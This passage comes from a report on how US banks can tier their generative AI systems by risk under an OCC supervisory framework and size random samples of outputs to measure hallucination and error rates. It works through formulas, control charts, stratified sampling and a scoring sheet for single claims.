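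| 2: High | Acts directly or carries much weight in a decision; a person monitors it; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting; customer communications that an agent initiates; handling of money-laundering alerts; code assistance for changes to internal code or data access |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; limited data sensitivity; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos; agent-assisted research |
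| 4: Low | No exposure of customer or financial data; no direct action; full human control | Internal productivity tools; general code assistance; general employee questions |

National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists the factors that examiners may consider. They include the consequences of a decision, whether it is reversible, how independently the system acts, what it has permission to do, how sensitive its data is, and whether the bank built or bought the system.

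Another factor is explainability, which Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes as whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough to meet its legal obligations. For example, a US lender that refuses credit generally has to tell the applicant why. If a system recommends a refusal and nobody can reconstruct the reasons, the lender cannot write an accurate notice.

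Technical sophistication matters much less. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions, which could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Suppose the agent pays every supplier invoice under $5,000 that matches an order. If someone has entered the wrong account number, the agent sends the money before anyone checks, and the bank may not get it back. The drafting model may make far more mistakes, but an employee reads each draft and can delete them.

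The factors in these accounts do not include how often a system errs. Two chatbots could be in the same tier even if one gives 100 wrong answers a month and the other 5,000. A bank can estimate the error rate from a random sample, and it would be sensible to base the amount of review on that rate as well as the tier.

### Placing the chatbot, the summariser and the drafting tool

If the customer chatbot only answers questions, it fits Tier 2 best. That tier's examples include customer communications that an agent initiates. Here the customer starts the conversation, but the chatbot's replies also reach the customer without approval. The chatbot does not fit Tier 3, where a person must approve the output, or Tier 4, because nobody controls each answer. It does not fit Tier 1 well either, because a bank that quoted the wrong penalty for closing a deposit early, for example, can usually refund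 the difference. If the bank later allowed the chatbot to close deposits, the use would move towards Tier 1.

Tier 2 is the safer choice for the complaint summariser unless the agent who took the call has to check the summary before filing it. With that check, the bank could make a good case for Tier 3. The summariser supports staff decisions, as Tier 3 uses do, and the harm is often reversible, since a bank that overlooked a promised refund can still send it. But Tier 3 is also meant for uses with limited data sensitivity, and complaint calls can contain account details or a customer's explanation that illness caused a missed payment. Tier 3 also requires a person to approve the output, and without the agent's check, the colleague who reads the summary did not hear the call.

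A drafting tool used for emails about meeting rooms falls in Tier 4. If the same tool drafts letters to borrowers about missed payments, Tier 3 is the closest fit, even if a member of staff approves every word, because the tool has to handle customer data. The OCC divides code assistance in a similar way, with general help in Tier 4 and changes to internal code or data access in Tier 2. Crowell & Moring conclude that a coding tool's classification should reflect its permissions and possible effects instead of its label. A bank with one drafting tool might therefore need two entries in its inventory and a separate sample for each.

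None of this determines how many outputs a bank should read. According to the National Law Review, the OCC neither prescribes a scoring formula nor assigns fixed controls to each tier. Singapore's banks at least name two options, a random sample or a check of every output. A US bank that puts its chatbot in Tier 2 knows the chatbot may need stronger controls than a Tier 3 use, but has to decide for itself what those controls should be.

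### When human oversight counts

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) defines the two kinds of human oversight that the OCC distinguishes. A human in the loop gives approval before release, while a human on the loop actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

A monthly sampled review is neither of these, because by then the customer has had the answer for days or weeks. The chatbot's Tier 2 profile includes a human on the loop, so a bank that relied only on sampled review would lack one. The bank could fill this role by, for instance, giving a manager a live view of complaints and filter alerts and the power to stop the chatbot from answering questions about fees. The sample would still help find wrong answers that triggered no alert.

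Approval before release does not automatically count as effective oversight either. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate an output and to reject or change it. The OCC warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". High volumes are a particular problem, since an employee who approves 300 letters in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each, including the time to open the customer's record and compare the figures.

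Routine approval is also a weak basis for a lower risk tier. Singapore's draft guidelines had the same problem. Crowell & Moring suggest that banks may need to provide evidence of the oversight their risk assessments rely on, and that records of approvals and interventions can help. Such records could show that an employee approved most letters within five seconds, or never changed one.

They cannot show how many wrong letters the employee approved. For that, the bank needs a second person to check a random sample of the approved letters against the customers' records. Suppose the employee approves 6,000 letters in a month and the second person finds errors in six of 200. The best estimate is that about 180 letters with errors went out, though the true number could be as low as 70 or close to 400. Here the sample measures how well the approval works, and the bank could use it to decide whether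 the employee needs fewer letters or better access to the records.

### Monitoring, testing and the place of sampling

The OCC's framework has sixteen components, including performance monitoring, testing and internal audit, but none is devoted to sampling outputs. The National Law Review's summary of the framework mentions red teaming, other adversarial tests, "subjective" testing and the use of a language model as an automated judge, but not reviews of sampled outputs. No tier has fixed controls, so none has a fixed sample size. A bank could still use sampled review as part of its monitoring, and an examiner could ask about it.

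Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the OCC's view that validating a system at a single point in time may not be enough when its outputs vary or its behaviour changes. New instructions to the model or modifications by a supplier can change that behaviour. Reviewing a random sample of the latest answers checks the system in its current state.

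Morrison Foerster add that monitoring may address both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Random samples often miss rare events. If five of the chatbot's 100,000 monthly answers wrongly told customers they could skip a loan payment, the bank would have to read about 45,000 random answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Searching the log for answers that mention skipped or deferred payments would be far quicker, although it would miss any that used unexpected words.

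Tests can also show whether a particular control works. If a bank has set its chatbot to refer questions about loan arrears to staff, testers can ask 200 varied questions on the subject and count how many the chatbot answers instead of referring. This complements sampled review, because real customers may ask very few of these questions in a month.

According to Crowell & Moring, activity outside a system's approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result appears reasonable. If the bank has approved its chatbot only to explain account terms and a customer asks whether to sell some shares, a cautious, accurate answer would pass a review that looked only for false statements. The scoring sheet therefore needs a separate question about whether the chatbot should have answered. The bank should count these failures separately, or its rate of factual errors will include answers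 that were true.

Reviewers can judge scope only if they know what the chatbot was allowed to do when it answered. The National Law Review recommends that banks keep enough evidence to reconstruct important outputs, including the inputs, sources, approvals, overrides and system changes. For a question about a deposit penalty, that evidence would include the customer's words and the version of the terms the chatbot looked up. If the bank has kept only the answer, a reviewer may see that it is wrong but not whether the chatbot used an outdated document or misread a correct one.

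### What an examiner can require

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework contains no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank that reviews no sample of its chatbot's answers therefore breaks no rule in the framework.

Wrong answers may still break the law. The OCC identifies invented statements about fees, rates, account status and policies as a compliance risk. It suggests limiting what a system may tell customers, requiring verification where the impact is higher, and correcting errors promptly. A later section covers how to correct a wrong fee. A bank must describe fees accurately whether an employee or a chatbot answers the customer.

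This distinction affects what examiners can do about a weakness. Their main formal criticism is a matter requiring attention, a finding that the bank's management must address. According to Crowell & Moring, under standards in force since 2 November, the OCC can issue one only for an actual violation of a banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. Departing from the framework is not enough by itself, nor is a possible future violation. An examiner who thought a monthly sample of 20 chatbot answers was too small could raise the concern, but would need more than that for a formal finding. A chatbot that had already misquoted fees to thousands of customers would be a much more serious matter.

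The framework can be read as leaving room for judgement. A small bank with an internal drafting tool does not need the same review as a national bank with a customer chatbot, and Newsroom America notes that examiners should consider a community bank's size and complexity. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly as the technology changes. Leaving out a fixed percentage also avoids the weakness that the 10% mortgage sample has for small lenders.

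Read less favourably, the April exclusion leaves banks to guess what examiners will accept. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, made this criticism. It supported removing rules that did not fit language models but objected to putting nothing in their place, since examiners would still ask how a bank monitors and tests the models. It also pointed out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that the earlier model risk guidance was legally a rule. Banks therefore have some reason to doubt that documents labelled as guidance are optional.

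The November framework partly addresses this criticism, because banks can now see which subjects examiners may raise. Jones Day expects examiners to refer to it when they evaluate banks (*OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework*, 2026). The National Law Review advises banks to pay close attention to it when developing compliance programmes, although the OCC does not expect them to use it for self-assessment. The criticism still holds on sample size, because a bank cannot learn from the tiers whether an examiner would consider 200 chatbot answers a month enough.

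A bank can reduce the uncertainty about its sample size by recording the error rate the sample can detect. With 300 random answers a month, for example, it has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one wrong answer if the true error rate is 1%. An examiner who considers 1% too high for answers about fees can ask the bank to test for a lower rate, and the bank can calculate how many more answers it would have to read.

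## A worked example: sample sizes for a card-servicing assistant

Suppose a bank has an assistant that answers questions about its payment cards in 40,000 conversations a month. Customers ask when a payment is due, what a purchase abroad costs or how to dispute a charge. The bank counts a conversation as wrong if the assistant made at least one materially false statement in it, and right otherwise. The error rate is the share of conversations that are wrong.

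The calculations below assume that reviewers catch every error and never mark a correct conversation as wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on human checks of AI outputs, accepts this assumption where human error is negligible. Otherwise, a bank that knows how often its reviewers err can correct the estimate, as a later section explains. If the bank doesn't know, it generally cannot determine the true error rate from a single reviewer's mark on each output, however large the sample.

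### Finding at least one error

If the error rate is p, a random conversation is right with probability 1 − p, and n random conversations are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The bank wants at least a 95% chance of drawing an error, so the probability of a clean sample must be no more than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the bank rounds the result up to a whole number.

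| Error rate | Wrong conversations a month | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 400 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 40 | 2,995 |

The sample in each row is just large enough to contain about three errors on average, so an error ten times rarer takes about ten times as many reviews.

A bank that reads only 50 conversations a month will often miss a serious problem. At an error rate of 1%, the chance that none of the 50 contains an error is 0.99^50, or about 60%. The assistant would misinform 400 customers a month, and in most months the reviewers would report no errors. After three months, the chance that they had seen none would still be about 22%.

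The OCC's sampling handbook uses the same formula with other confidence levels. For a 1% error rate, examiners need 230 items at 90% confidence and 459 at 99%. They must choose the error rate and the confidence level before they select the items, and may not change either afterwards. The bank should follow the same rule. Otherwise, a manager who had planned to rule out a 1% error rate could switch to 2% after seeing one error in the sample.

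### What a clean sample rules out

The bank can also use the formula in reverse. If it has read n random conversations and found no errors, it can calculate the highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time. For samples of more than about 30, this rate is very close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The 3 is a rounded value of −ln(0.05), which is 2.996.

After 50 clean reviews, the upper limit is therefore 3/50, or 6% (5.8% by the exact formula), which is about 2,400 wrong conversations a month. After 300 clean reviews, it falls to 1%, or 400 conversations. A report to managers should give this limit beside the zero, because managers who see only "no errors in 50 conversations" may not realize that there could plausibly be almost 2,400 errors that month.

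Medical researchers often use the rule for side effects that they looked for in a trial and did not find. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting no events does not prove that a treatment never causes them, and advises readers to ask how thorough the search was. The same question applies to the bank, because if its reviewers read the assistant's answers without opening the customer's record, 300 clean reviews are little evidence that the assistant quoted the right balance.

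The 3 holds only for 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, another medical paper, recommends a formula for clean samples that lets researchers choose a different confidence level. For the card assistant, a bank that wanted 99% confidence would use 4.6 instead of 3, so 300 clean reviews would rule out only error rates above about 1.5%.

### Measuring the error rate

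Finding an error tells the bank that errors exist, but not how many. To measure the rate with a margin of d on either side, the usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and p is the rate the bank expects. If the bank expects 5% and wants a margin of two percentage points, it needs 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or 457 reviews after rounding up. Fannie Mae's statistical option for mortgage lenders uses the same confidence level and margin. Because the margin is squared, halving it to one point takes about four times as many reviews, or 1,825.

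If the expected error rate is 1%, a margin of two percentage points requires only 96 reviews, but more than a third of such samples would contain no errors. A margin of half a point would make more sense but requires 1,522 reviews.

The formula relies on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which fits poorly when errors are few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small tests of language models with known accuracy. With 100 questions per test, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. If a model gets every question right, the interval shrinks to zero width, as if the result were certain.

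The usual interval is even less reliable for a bank's assistant, which should nearly always be right, than for the paper's simulated models, which ranged evenly from very poor to perfect. If the true error rate is 1% and the bank reads 100 conversations, the interval will contain the true rate only about 63% of the time, because it misses whenever the sample contains no errors.

The bank can instead use an exact interval, which is based on the binomial distribution of the number of errors in a random sample. Suppose reviewers find three errors in 299 conversations. The observed rate is 1.0%, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, whereas the usual formula would give a lower end below zero. In a month of 40,000 conversations, the exact interval corresponds to between about 80 and 1,160 conversations with errors, with a best estimate of 400.

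Exact intervals are somewhat cautious. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which is usually narrower and which standard statistical software can calculate. For three errors in 299 it gives about 0.3% to 2.9%, so the choice of interval hardly matters here. The bank should report the interval alongside the 1.0% estimate, because a manager who read only "400 wrong conversations" might plan for 400 apologies when the bank could need nearly three times as many.

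Sometimes the bank needs only an upper limit on the error rate. For three errors in 299, the OCC's tables give an upper limit of 2.57%. This is lower than the two-sided interval's 2.9% because the whole 5% risk of being wrong is at the upper end instead of being split between both ends. If reviewers find one error in 299, the observed rate is 0.3% but the upper limit is 1.58%, so the bank cannot claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%.

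### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

None of these formulas includes the number of conversations, so a fixed percentage has the same weakness here as in mortgage reviews. Suppose the bank reviewed 1% of the conversations in each of its systems. The card assistant would get 400 reviews a month, a reasonable number. A new assistant for borrowers in arrears, with 2,000 conversations a month, would get only 20, although its mistakes could do far more harm. Even if one in 20 of its conversations contained an error, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that the sample included none of them. An assistant that answered a million questions a month about branch hours would get 10,000 reviews, enough to measure a 1% error rate to within 0.2 percentage points, which is more precise than the bank needs.

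Volume does matter when the sample is a large part of the population, since each conversation read then leaves noticeably less to be uncertain about. The bank can reduce the sample with the finite-population correction, which replaces n with:

n / (1 + (n − 1) / N)

N is the number of conversations in the population. For the card assistant, the correction reduces 457 reviews to 452, which isn't worth the trouble. If the assistant handled only 600 conversations a month, the correction would reduce 457 reviews to 260.

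*Accelerating Discovery* (2025), a study that used a language model to screen research papers, gives a real example between these extremes. With 8,482 possible sources, a margin of five points and an assumed proportion of 50%, the study needed a sample of 368 sources, compared with 385 without the correction. Assuming 50% is cautious because it produces the largest sample.

The correction is appropriate when the question is about one particular month. If the bank read all 600 conversations, it would know exactly how many were wrong that month, but it would still be uncertain how often the assistant would be wrong in the next. To estimate that, the bank should leave the correction out, because the 600 conversations are only a sample of what the assistant might say.

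### Detecting a change

Suppose reviewers find three errors in 299 conversations in March and seven in 299 in April. The observed error rate more than doubled, but ten errors would split at least this unevenly between the two months about a third of the time even if the assistant had not changed.

To plan a sample that can detect a change, the bank has to choose how large a rise it needs to notice, how often it will accept a false alarm, and how often it will accept missing a real rise. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the NIST/SEMATECH statistics handbook for engineers, works through an example from manufacturing. A manager's product line is running at about 10% defective, and he wants to know if the rate reaches 20%. He accepts a 5% risk of stopping the line for nothing and a 10% risk of missing the rise, which gives him 90% power. The formula is:

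n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is the old rate, p₁ is the new rate, and 1.645 and 1.282 correspond to the 5% and 10% risks. With p₀ = 0.10 and p₁ = 0.20, the formula gives about 102 items. NIST adds a small correction because defects come in whole numbers, which raises the total to 112.

The card assistant needs a larger sample because its error rate is lower. To notice a rise from 1% to 3%, the bank needs 366 reviews, or 416 with the correction. It could investigate whenever it found nine or more errors in 416 conversations. That would happen in about one month in 40 if the rate were still 1%, and in almost nine months out of ten if it had risen to 3%. To notice a rise from 1% to only 2%, the bank would need 1,278 reviews.

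These numbers apply only if the bank already knows the old rate well. If it has only one earlier month of reviews to compare with, the rates for both months are uncertain, and it needs more than twice as many reviews in each. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% would then take about 840 reviews a month. The bank would therefore benefit from building a reliable baseline before trying to detect changes.

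### Control charts

A control chart is a simple way to make the comparison every month. The bank plots each month's error rate on a graph with a line at the baseline rate and limits on either side. It investigates when a month falls outside the limits and otherwise treats the ups and downs as chance. Factories have long used a version for the share of defective items, called a p-chart. Its limits are usually the baseline rate plus or minus three standard errors:

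p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

According to NCSS's *P Charts*, a manual for statistical software, the first series of samples normally sets the baseline. Suppose the bank reads 299 conversations a month for six months and finds 18 errors in 1,794. The baseline is 1.0%, and the limits for a month of 299 reviews are −0.7% and 2.7%. The lower limit has no use here because the rate cannot fall below zero. The upper limit equals 8.2 errors, so the bank investigates when it finds nine or more in a month.

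With so few errors, the bank should check the limit against the binomial distribution, not the normal one. SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* states that the binomial distribution applies only if every item in the sample has the same chance of failing. Drawing at random from the whole month meets this condition, even if questions about foreign fees are harder than questions about payment dates. A sample of 299 conversations all taken from one Monday would not represent the month. In a random sample, nine or more errors would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 200.

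A limit that gives so few false alarms also makes the chart slow to react. If the error rate tripled to 3%, the chance of an alarm would be only slightly more than half in the first month and about four in five within two months. A bank that found this too slow could investigate whenever a month had seven or more errors, but it would then have a false alarm about one month in 30.

The bank also cannot use a control chart to judge whether its usual error rate is acceptable. If the assistant had been wrong in 5% of conversations from the start, the baseline would be 5%, and every month's rate could fall within the limits while 2,000 customers received wrong information. The bank needs to set a separate maximum for the error rate.

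### Pooling months and starting again

The bank can estimate the error rate more precisely without extra reviews by pooling months. Three errors in 299 conversations give a range of 0.2% to 2.9%, while nine errors in 897 conversations over three months narrow it to about 0.5% to 1.9%. Pooling works only if the assistant stayed the same throughout. Because it can hide a bad month, it makes sense to check each month on the control chart and pool only for the quarterly estimate.

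When the assistant changes, the old baseline may no longer apply, even if the language model stays the same. iason's *Model Risk Management of GenAI Workflows* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a paper on banks' use of generative AI, lists updates to prompts, the documents a system looks up, connections with other software and safety filters. The paper recommends that banks treat all of these as model changes. Any of them can materially alter how the system behaves. For example, a new instruction to keep answers short could lead the card assistant to leave out the condition a customer must meet to get a fee waived.

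After a major change, the bank should first compare the new results with the old limits to see if the change has made the assistant worse. It can then start a new baseline. NCSS's software can divide a chart into stages, each with its own limits, for this purpose.

Waiting a month for the first results would be careless. The bank could read 59 random conversations from the first day, which would take about six hours at six minutes each. If all 59 are right, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, which rules out a disastrous change but not a moderate one. It can read another 299 during the following month and, if those are all right too, rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence.

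This becomes difficult if the bank edits the prompt every week. With 299 reviews a month, each version would get about 70, and finding no errors in them would rule out only error rates above about 4%. The bank could review more conversations, but it would be cheaper to collect small edits and release them together once a month. Urgent corrections, such as a new fee, could still go out at once, with the date marked on the chart.

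### Products and languages

A random sample of all conversations contains few about the smaller products. Suppose 24,000 of the card assistant's conversations are about credit cards, 14,000 about debit cards and 2,000 about business cards. If the bank divides 299 reviews in proportion and rounds up, it reads 180, 105 and 15 conversations. Fifteen are far too few to judge how the assistant handles business cards, because even if 5% of the 2,000 conversations were wrong, the reviewers would find no errors almost half the time.

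Stratified sampling divides a population into groups and draws a random sample from each. The OCC's handbook gives an example of proportional stratified sampling in which a bank made 20,000 loans through three channels and examiners drew 18, 8 and 5 files. They found two exceptions, both among the five files from the smallest channel. They could put an upper limit of 20% on the exception rate for all 20,000 loans, but they could not state a limit for that channel alone. If they were concerned about the channel, they could treat it as its own population and draw a new sample.

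The card bank can do this from the beginning for any group it needs to know about. Language is a good example, because a model may work well in English and badly in a language with much less training text. Suppose 35,600 of the conversations are in English, 4,000 in Spanish and 400 in Vietnamese. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error in each language if 1% of its conversations are wrong, the bank could read 299 conversations in English and 299 in Spanish. It would need only 211 in Vietnamese because there are so few conversations in total, although that is more than half of them.

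The bank must then weight the results, because it has read a much larger share of the Vietnamese conversations. It multiplies each language's error rate by that language's share of all conversations and adds the products.

| Language | Share of conversations | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated wrong conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89% | 3 of 299 | 1.0% | 357 |
| Spanish | 10% | 9 of 299 | 3.0% | 120 |
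| Vietnamese | 1% | 21 of 211 | 10.0% | 40 |
| All | 100% | 33 of 809 | 1.3% (weighted) | 517 |

Dividing 33 by 809 would give an error rate of 4.1%, more than three times the correct overall rate of 1.3%. Reporting only the overall rate would also be a mistake, because Vietnamese speakers would have received a wrong statement in one conversation out of ten. A proportional sample of 299 would have included about three of their conversations.

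The three samples together require 809 reviews a month instead of 299. A bank that could not do that many could review conversations in the less-used languages once a quarter, when there would be 1,200 Vietnamese conversations to draw from. It could also stop offering the assistant in Vietnamese until the assistant worked better in that language. Testing whether the assistant treats groups of customers unequally requires other samples, which a later section covers.

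### Several claims in one conversation

Suppose each conversation contains eight factual claims, so reviewers check 2,392 claims across 299 conversations. This gives the bank less information than 2,392 independent claims would, because claims in the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. If the assistant looks up the wrong card at the start, for example, it may then misstate the fee, the interest rate and the credit limit. Those three errors have one cause, so the bank learns little more from them than it would from one error.

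*GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, cites the standard measure of this problem from survey research, the design effect:

1 + ρ × (m − 1)

The number of claims in a conversation is m, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly errors occur together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if a conversation's claims are either all correct or all wrong. With eight claims and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 7, or 3.1. The 2,392 claims then give about as much precision as 770 independent ones. If 1% of the claims are wrong, the margin of error is about 0.7 points, compared with 0.4 points if the claims were treated as independent.

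The bank can estimate the margin directly with software such as *evalci* (2026), a free program for comparing language models. It repeatedly draws whole groups of related results from the data at random and records how much the overall rate varies between draws. For the card assistant, each group would be a conversation. *GYROval* mentions about 50 groups as the customary minimum, so 20 very long conversations would be too few even if they contained hundreds of claims.

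For a monthly report, counting conversations is simpler than counting false claims. The OCC's handbook has an equivalent example with loans. Examiners test 45 loans for compliance with the appraisal rules and find two violations in one loan and one in another. They count two exceptions, because their conclusion is about how many loans have violations. The bank can still log every false claim separately to find its cause.

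When the handbook's examiners test one sample of loans against three laws, they calculate a separate upper limit for each law and do not add the violations together. The card bank could likewise report wrong fees separately from wrong instructions about stolen cards. Suppose all three errors in its 299 conversations concern fees. The sample then contains no errors about stolen cards, but if only 15 of the conversations were about stolen cards, the assistant could still be wrong in up to 18% of such conversations.

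### An illustrative plan for four risk tiers

The bank can now set a sample size for each of its AI systems from the error rate it could not tolerate. This plan uses the names of the four tiers in the OCC's framework for examiners, but the systems, rates and sample sizes are invented. Each sample has at least a 95% chance of containing an error if the true rate is at the intolerable level. The hours assume six minutes per review, since a reviewer must read a whole conversation or document and check it against the customer's record, but a real bank should time its own reviewers.

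| Tier | System | Intolerable error rate | Random sample | Reviewer hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Refunds disputed charges without approval | 0.1% | 2,995 a month | 300 |
| 2: High | Card-servicing assistant | 1% | 299 a month | 30 |
| 3: Moderate | Summarises disputes for staff, who approve each summary | 3% | 99 a month | 10 |
| 4: Low | Drafts internal emails | 5% | 59 a quarter | 2 |

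The bank bases these rates on what it could put right. At a 1% error rate, the card assistant gives wrong information in 400 conversations a month. Suppose that is about as many customers as the complaints team could contact in a month. A higher rate would leave some customers with wrong information, so the bank treats 1% as intolerable. A refund to the wrong account is harder to put right than wrong information, and if the refund system makes 20,000 payments a month, even a 0.1% error rate would send 20 to the wrong account. The OCC's examiners reason similarly, choosing a lower rate and a higher level of confidence where an exception could do more harm to customers.

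iason's summary suggests starting systems in a higher tier if they deal with the public and draw on information that changes often. The card assistant meets both conditions, since customers use it directly and its fee tables change. The summary also recommends that the tier determine how often a bank monitors a system, so the plan calls for reviewing email drafts only every three months. A bank that changes the drafting tool should review the drafts sooner than the next quarter.

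The plan needs about 340 hours a month, or between two and three full-time reviewers. Reading all 40,000 card conversations would take 4,000 hours, or about 30 people. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, treats human review as a budget that a firm spends within a limit on risk. Almost 90% of the reviewers' time here goes to refunds. The bank could probably use that time better, because software can compare each refund with the disputed transaction and the customer's account number. Reviewers could then concentrate on whether the refund was justified, which is harder to check automatically.

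However, requiring a clean sample every month would cause many false alarms. If the card assistant's true error rate were only 0.2%, a fifth of the intolerable level, a sample of 299 would still contain at least one error in about 45% of months. If the bank treated each of these months as a failure, managers would soon stop taking failures seriously.

A larger sample with a few permitted errors separates good systems from bad ones much better. With 628 reviews and up to two errors allowed, an assistant with a 1% error rate would still pass less than 5% of the time. One with a 0.2% error rate would fail only about 13% of the time, instead of 45%. The bank could read 314 conversations a month and decide every two months, which adds only 15 reviews a month to the plan. It would still correct every error it found, including the permitted ones.

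*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on industrial inspection, gives the customary risks as a 5% chance of rejecting a good batch and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one. It suggests reducing the 10% where defective items are costly. The card bank already uses 5% instead. Reducing its 13% chance of a false alarm to the customary 5% would require more reviews.

The bank has to set the number of reviews and permitted errors in advance. If reviewers found three errors in 628 conversations and then kept reading until the rate looked better, the 95% confidence would no longer hold. The OCC has examiners draw a new sample if they need to test more items after seeing the results.

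An automated judge could reduce the number of human reviews the bank needs to measure a rate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate how many are needed when a language model also scores the outputs. The reduction depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's scores can predict. If R² were 0.3, the 457 reviews needed to estimate a rate of 5% to within two percentage points would fall to about 320.

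The bank would have to estimate R² from a pilot in which people and the automated judge scored the same conversations. A pilot that was too small or unrepresentative could lead the bank to overestimate R² and plan too few human reviews. This is a particular risk for the card assistant because, at an error rate of 1%, a pilot of 300 conversations would contain only about three errors on which to test the judge.

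## Defining and counting hallucinations in a pilot on 100 excerpts

The calculations for the card assistant assumed that every conversation was plainly right or wrong. In practice, a bank has to define an error before it can count any, and a published error rate means little without its definition. Banks might be tempted to compare their own rates with the one reported in *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* (Sharma, 2026). Sharma, who works on model risk at the US bank Citi, proposed a set of controls for generative AI and tried them in a pilot on 100 excerpts from public documents about financial risk. The hallucination rate fell from 14.2% to 3.1%.

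Sharma used a fixed version of GPT-4, from June 2023, so that model updates could not affect the results. The abstract does not define a hallucination, identify the scorers or give the unit of the two rates. It also doesn't show how much each control contributed to the improvement, which makes the 3.1% hard to interpret. According to Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026), Sharma considers having a person in the loop the most important control against hallucination. If people corrected the outputs before the second count, 3.1% would be a net rate, like a mortgage lender's defect rate after some defects have been fixed, and the model might have hallucinated no less often than before. Scorers who knew which outputs came from the new controls might also have judged them more leniently.

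### What 14.2% could be a share of

Marking each of the 100 outputs once as right or wrong would give whole-number percentages, which the reported rates are not. Scoring every excerpt the same number of times, from two to seven, would not produce both rates either. Ten judgements per excerpt would give both rates exactly, with 142 hallucinations in 1,000 before the controls and 31 after. Those judgements could be of single claims or of repeated answers about the same excerpt. The number of judgements could also have varied between excerpts. In that case, the smallest total that gives both rates after rounding is 127 judgements per round, with 18 hallucinations before the controls and four after.

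The uncertainty depends on which of these is closest to the truth. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, the type recommended earlier for small counts. The last row assumes that errors in the same excerpt tend to occur together, with ρ = 0.3 as in the card example.

| Assumed judgements per round | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 127, independent | 9.2% to 21.3% | 1.2% to 7.8% |
| 1,000, independent | 12.2% to 16.5% | 2.2% to 4.4% |
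| 1,000, ten in each excerpt | 10.5% to 18.9% | 1.6% to 5.9% |

The two ranges don't overlap in any row, so the fall was probably not due to chance. Sharma reports a p-value below 0.001, meaning a difference at least this large would occur less than once in 1,000 pilots if the controls had no effect. With 127 judgements per round, a standard comparison of two separate samples would give about 0.002, so Sharma probably had more judgements or used a more sensitive test that compared each excerpt with itself across rounds.

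A significant result in this pilot may not carry over to a bank's current systems, because prompts that helped a model from 2023 may not help a newer one. JurisTech (2026), a software vendor, tested whether models would notice missing information or invent it, using 45 lending questions that had no correct answer. One model, GLM 5.1, became less reliable when given a prompt meant to make it more truthful.

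Public risk documents are also easier to work with than most of what a bank's chatbot handles. They are edited, and the model may have seen some of them in training. A customer's question may be vague, and answering it may depend on an account record that no public document resembles. Sharma advises validating generative AI before use. He based this advice on further tests, but Risk.net reports that he withheld the results as confidential. In the same issue of the journal, staff at the German bank Commerzbank describe how they validated Ava, an avatar that answers customers. The journal's editor, Cruz (2026), writes in *Editor's Letter* that their method combines tests with real-time monitoring.

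### A scoring sheet for single claims

A bank can make its own hallucination rate easier to interpret by defining hallucination on the scoring sheet. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) distinguishes statements that contradict the source from statements that add something the source does not contain. An added statement may still be true, as when a complaint summary correctly names the town where the customer's branch is, although nobody mentioned it on the call. If the sheet has only one box for hallucinations, reviewers would count that detail the same way as an invented fee.

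The reviewer first splits the output into single claims, each of which could be true or false by itself. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, by Pesaranghader and Li (2026), two employees of the Canadian bank CIBC, gives similar advice for software that measures a model's uncertainty. One score for a whole summary doesn't show which fact is doubtful. The reviewer then looks for the passage or record behind each claim and gives the claim one of four marks.

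| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Supported | The current source contains the claim, or the claim follows directly from it |
| Contradicted | The current source gives different information |
| Unsupported | The reviewer has the right sources, and nothing in them backs the claim |
| Not checkable | No source available to the reviewer could settle the claim |

Contradicted and unsupported claims both count as hallucinations, but the bank should report them separately because some unsupported claims are true.

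The reviewer has to check claims against the current source, which may not be the one the chatbot used. Suppose a fee rose in March, and in April the chatbot quotes the old fee from an outdated document. The answer is faithful to the document but factually wrong, and Alansari and Luqman treat faithfulness and factuality as separate standards. The customer will pay the new fee, so the reviewer marks the claim as contradicted.

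Three other codes record problems that the four marks miss or describe too broadly:

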